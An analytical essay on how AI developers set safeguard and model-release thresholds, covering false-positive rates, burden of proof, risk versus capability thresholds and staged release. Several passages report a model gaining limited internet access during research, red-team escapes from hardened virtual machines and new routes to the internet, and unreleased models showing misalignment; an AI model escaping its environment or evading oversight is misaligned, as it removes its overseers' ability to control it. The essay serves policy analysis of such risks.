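Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect the new cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than the previous ones. The same announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still may not write exploits, carry out attack tests or search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a technique more often used for attack.

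If 30 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for finding vulnerabilities in source code, the new policy alone would have reduced the total to 70, and the classifier would have needed to remove only 30 more to reach the 60% reduction. If "the previous safeguards" means the July classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests than the one at launch, the reduction since launch is smaller than 60%.

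Test results in the system card support treating vulnerabilities and exploits differently. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and the weaker Opus 5, which already allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities, on widely used open-source software. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so allowing such searches in Fable 5.1 gives attackers little that they couldn't get from Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities. It took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5, and wrote working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Wrongly allowing a request for an exploit therefore adds much more harm than wrongly allowing a search for flaws, so exploit requests deserve a stricter threshold.

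Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic also widened the safety margin for the requests it still blocks, in line with the expected-cost rule for a higher R. But the company expected significantly fewer false blocks than at Fable 5's launch, though still more than with Opus 5. Moving the threshold alone can't both widen the margin and reduce false blocks, so the expected reduction must come from the better classifier, the shorter list of forbidden tasks, or both. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but that covers only the worst failures and is little guide to how often ordinary attacks succeed.

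Anthropic kept its existing biology safeguards because Mythos 5.1, though more capable than Mythos 5, remained below the company's next risk tier. That was right only if R had hardly risen, or if the August threshold had been strict enough to allow for some increase. Anthropic continued to send life-science research questions to an Opus model. It had enrolled the first participants in a programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, and expected to open enrolment to other scientists soon. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic again offered a guarded model to the public and a Mythos version to vetted users.

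## Model-release reviews and the burden of proof

The operator of a request filter can at least measure how many harmless requests it blocks, because the filter makes millions of small decisions. Release reviews involve only a few large decisions a year, which is too few to draw a trade-off curve. Suppose a company has released eight of its most capable models and none has led to a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a 31% chance of catastrophe per release. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take 299 releases without a catastrophe, and the older models would still be a poor guide to a more capable new one.

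The harms from a mistaken release are also correlated, because the release helps all attackers at once, whereas a filter's mistakes mostly help one at a time. Suppose one policy leads to ten attacks every year and another has a 1% chance each year of leading to 1,000. The expected number of attacks is the same, so the expected-cost rule treats the policies alike if every attack does equal damage. But 1,000 attacks in the same year could overwhelm hospitals or repair teams, in which case each does more damage and the cost ratio R should be higher.

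How a company releases a model also changes R. Suppose a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a month. If the company runs it on its own servers and would notice the problem and withdraw the model within three months, releasing it does up to 30 units of harm. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and if they stay useful to attackers for three years, the release does 360 units of harm.

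### Who has to prove what

Reviewers can't measure their error rates, so their default when the evidence is inconclusive matters a lot. Under a *rule-in* standard, they block a model only if someone shows that it is dangerous. Under a *rule-out* standard, they block it until someone shows that it is safe. Each default sets a threshold. If "shows" means 95% sure, reviewers using a rule-in standard release any model with less than a 95% chance of being dangerous, and those using a rule-out standard release only models with less than a 5% chance. By the rule for known costs, the rule-out threshold is right if R is 19. The rule-in threshold is right only if withholding a harmless model is 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. Few people would accept that ratio where the danger is a catastrophe. Strong versions of the precautionary principle are rule-out standards that require near-certainty.

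An extreme default can make testing pointless. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the company's tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. A model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and one that is flagged has a 31% chance. Reviewers who block only above 95% would release the model whatever the result, and those who release only below 1% would always withhold it. The tests can change the decision only if the threshold lies between 2.7% and 31%, which corresponds to an R between 2.25 and 36.

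More precise tests reduce the number of doubtful cases. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the measured score has a standard error of 10 points. Reviewers can be 95% sure that a model is below the line if it scores under about 64, and 95% sure that it is above the line if it scores over about 96. With a standard error of 2 points, the doubtful range shrinks to about 77 to 83. A rule-out standard gets harder to meet as models approach the line, even if none has crossed it, because more of them score in the doubtful range.

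In early 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out that it had was increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.

The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If a developer is allowed to release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, it has little reason to run tests that might reveal danger, and outsiders usually can't run them before release. This is a good argument for making the developer produce the evidence. How strong the evidence must be is a separate question, since a regulator could require thorough testing and still set the threshold at 1/(1 + R).

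### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Reviewers also need to decide what to measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for example that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points. (The computing power used to train a model is a third possible measure, but they think it suitable only for selecting models that need a closer look.)

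A *risk model*, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, connects the two. A very simple one for attacks with a biological weapon might be:

**added attacks = groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success**

If 20 groups try each year and 1% get past the safeguards, a model stays within the 0.1-point limit as long as it raises a group's chance of success by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The capability threshold can then be set at 0.5 points. If 200 groups try, it falls to 0.05 points. Two models with the same abilities can therefore pose very different risks, depending on who wants to misuse them and how well the safeguards work.

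Koessler and colleagues give several arguments for risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, while a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. The same risk limit can apply to different dangers, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow, without anyone noticing, a one in 10,000 chance of disaster from biology and a one in 100 chance from hacking. A company that sets a limit in advance also finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A regulator that sets only the limit leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

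The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. Risk thresholds also create an incentive to underestimate the risk. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate the probability of each stage of an attack. That makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but errors still multiply. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their stage, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true probability.

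Somebody must also choose the acceptable level of risk, and other industries provide little guidance because their limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British regulator accepts a one-in-a-million chance per year of such an accident in the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss regulator rejects a one-in-a-billion chance for fixed installations and tunnels.

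Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but the capability thresholds still depend on those estimates. A company that can't tell whether 20 or 200 groups will try to misuse its model can't tell where to set the capability threshold. Publishing the risk model would at least let outsiders dispute its inputs one at a time. They regard regulators, not companies, as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

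### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses capability thresholds. It is concerned with *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
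| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant | Fully automates AI research |

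OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company releases a model at the High level for biology or hacking. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development. The 2025 framework didn't specify which safeguards would be enough at that level, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. Because the person who decides also answers for the company's revenue, they are likely to give less weight than society would to the harm of wrongly allowing a release, relative to the harm of wrongly blocking one.

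If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

The expected-cost rule supports part of this, since R is lower when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may all behave recklessly because each expects the others to. Suppose the first unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a severe attack by 5 percentage points and each later one adds 0.2. If five companies each assume that another will go first, each counts only 0.2 points as its own contribution, but together they add 5.8. OpenAI's clause largely avoids this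 problem because it requires an actual release, not just a forecast of one. Safeguards could still decline gradually if several companies had such clauses and kept adjusting to one another, although the requirement to stay more protective than the rival would slow this.

### The current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks

Anthropic changed its approach considerably in 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it proposes a rule-out standard, which requires a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly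 more likely. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone.

Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make the argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

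Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This weakens the case for pausing alone but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, five companies each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and if one drops out, the chance that at least one does so falls from 41% to 34%. That is a reduction of about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 if no other company were releasing models. Anthropic would add that a company that pauses may lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. That loss could offset the gain, but the claim is hard to verify, and a company that wants to keep going has an obvious motive to believe it.

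In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve each report. If the argument depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

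Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, stays closer to the older approach. The company tests for "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. As a safety margin, it sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. A model that reaches none counts as acceptable, while one that reaches a level needs safeguards and a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Lower "tracked" levels cover significant but less than severe harm. One of them uses rule-out wording and applies when a model is so good at evading oversight that the company "cannot rule out" its undermining human control.

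When judging the remaining risk, Google DeepMind may consider how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar ones, and what rivals already offer. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require itself to announce that a rival's model influenced the decision. It also says only that "the appropriate governance function" decides. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and notes the reliance on internal judgement.

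### Four decisions made under doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for previous models, that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could. The company's policy at the time required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards.

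Releasing the model with safeguards was a much easier decision than withholding it would have been, because the safeguards inconvenience users little. Suppose withholding a harmless model is 1,000 times as bad as releasing it with unnecessary filters. If a 5% chance of danger would justify withholding it, a chance of about 0.005% justifies the filters, provided they work. Being unable to rule out danger is therefore a reasonable basis for adding such safeguards, though it might be a poor reason to withhold a model.

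A company can also make a rule-out standard easier to meet by requiring less of its safeguards. About a week before the Opus 4 release, Anthropic revised its policy so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. Although this explanation is plausible, a change made just before a standard applies deserves more scrutiny than one made long before, because the company already knows what meeting the standard will require.

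In April 2026, Anthropic had strong evidence of how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking, but it was unclear whether the model could be offered to the public safely. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, about two months before it offered Fable 5 to the public. None of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about hacking, so the most prominent case of a company withholding a model seems to have come from a judgement outside the thresholds it had written down in advance. That reflects well on the company's judgement, but outsiders can't predict or check such decisions as they could with a published rule.

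OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to say that Astra had reached that level. A rule-in standard would have kept Astra classified below Critical for those 25 days. The early warning was correct, which is some evidence for the rule-out approach, but one case can't show how often such warnings are false. OpenAI later released Astra with additional safeguards.

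On 18 August, between those two announcements, OpenAI paused some of its training and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

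In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet during research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and doubted that safety cases for AI training could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

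Training resumed in an environment with no live internet connection. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Such attacks are better evidence than a written assurance, but they can't show that no route remains. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the resulting system, which includes safety cases and reviews both before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. The company can also stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

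These changes move the review earlier. A model in training can do harm before any customer sees it, so a review held only before release would come too late to prevent that harm. But mistakenly blocking a model at this stage delays every later use of it and any research that would have built on it.

### The cost of withholding a model

A threshold depends on both costs, so a framework that leaves out the cost of withholding a harmless model is incomplete as a decision rule. The three companies differ in how far they count it:

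| Company | What its framework counts on the other side |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The criteria for judging safeguards include no benefit of release, but reviewers should try to recommend steps that disrupt as little as possible |
| Anthropic | Each risk report must explain whether benefits justify the risks, with no common unit or minimum |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards should be proportionate; the benefits of publishing weights and the "costs to innovation" of security can justify weaker protection |

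Ordinary benefits can matter even when the possible harm is severe, contrary to one defence of OpenAI's omission. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month to its users, or about $3 each for 330 million people, and a severe harm would cost $300 billion. A month's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than about 0.33 percentage points. A delay may do that for a model with Critical abilities and weak safeguards, but this is doubtful for a model whose total risk is 0.1%. By the same figures, if OpenAI's September pause delayed its next model by 11 days, it needed to lower the chance of a severe harm by about 0.12 points to be worthwhile.

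A better defence of reporting only on risk is that executives don't need a checklist to remind them of the cost of delay, because every month of it loses the company revenue. Leaving benefits out of the report also keeps executives from pressuring the safety group to find ones that offset the risk. Benefits are easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's policy, for example, lets the company count its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit, and a company could use that argument to justify almost any release.

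Revenue is a poor measure of what the public loses when a company withholds a model. Koessler and colleagues make this point about maritime regulators, who estimate an industry's benefits from its revenues. Scientific advances often benefit people who never pay for them, as does security work that protects everyone who uses a program. Executives left to estimate the cost of withholding a model will therefore count the revenue their company would lose, but tend to miss the benefits to everyone else.

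The omission is hardest to defend when wrongly blocking a model and wrongly allowing it could both lead to severe harm. A review that counts only the attacks a model would enable might withhold it even if defenders could use it to prevent more attacks than it enabled. Google DeepMind does give defence some weight, citing the potential for automated cyberdefence as one reason not to recommend even tighter security against the theft of models that can help attackers.

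A safety group could count both the severe harms a release would cause and those it would prevent, in the same unit, and leave commercial benefits to the executives. This would correct the most serious error without requiring the group to estimate the value of convenience. Estimates of harm prevented would need the same scrutiny as estimates of harm caused, since developers have a strong incentive to overestimate how much harm a release would prevent.

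Nuclear regulators have another way to weigh costs without letting them justify any level of risk. In Britain, they treat an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An AI company could adopt the same structure. Costs would then influence the decision in the middle range, but no amount of profit would justify releasing a model above the upper limit. The company would still have to say what ratio is grossly disproportionate, which means choosing an R.

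### Releasing a model in stages

A company that doesn't know the costs can sometimes learn them by releasing a model to a few users first. OpenAI lists gradual release to wider groups among its possible safeguards. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, q the chance that a trial would reveal this in time, L the loss avoided by stopping there, and c the average cost of the delay. If we ignore harm during the trial itself, it is worthwhile when:

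**p × q × L > c**

Suppose p is 10%, L is 1,000 and c is 30. The trial then needs more than a 30% chance of revealing the danger. Suppose also that a dangerous model causes one noticeable incident per 100,000 people who use it for a month.

| Three-month trial with 100,000 people | Expected incidents if the model is dangerous | Chance of at least one | Chance of danger after a quiet trial |
|---|---|---|---|
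| Ordinary users | 3 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Trusted users, a tenth as likely to misuse it | 0.3 | 26% | 7.6% |

The trial with ordinary users is worthwhile for detecting misuse, but the one with trusted users isn't. The central weakness of staged release is that the people who are safest to start with are the least likely to behave like attackers, so a trial among them without misuse is little evidence of what attackers would do. It is much better evidence of the harm of wrongly blocking the model, because trusted users can report how useful the model is to them and how often its safeguards get in their way. The trial may also reveal dangerous behaviour by the model itself, which doesn't depend on the user's intentions.

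Restricted access can be worthwhile even if the company learns nothing from it. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, they had a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The size of that advantage depends on how fast they can fix the flaws. If defenders find 1,000 flaws in two months and fix 200, attackers with the next model can still look for the other 800. Early access also reaches only the organisations the company selects, so it works better for the makers of widely used software than for thousands of small hospitals.

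*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that misuse in biology and hacking is relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably occur and be noticed before anything large. This is plausible for hacking, where many attackers try many targets, but less convincing for biological weapons. A group might make one attempt after years of preparation, and withdrawing the model wouldn't erase what the group had already learned. Koessler and colleagues raise the same problem with measuring risk over 12 months, since a weapon that takes longer to develop would fall outside that period.

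Each stage also has to be reversible in practice. Once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it harms them more than never offering it would, as users found when Fable 5 became unavailable for 19 days. Competition also shortens the stages. A company that plans six months of limited access may cut it to two if a rival is about to release a similar model.

Publishing the weights is the hardest step to prepare for, because outsiders can then retrain the model and remove its safeguards, which no trial on the company's own servers can reproduce. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a retrained version before any such release, to approximate what attackers could do. A company can also keep the weights private until other public models have the same abilities. By then, publication adds less danger, and the company has had months of ordinary use from which to judge what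 people lose by waiting.
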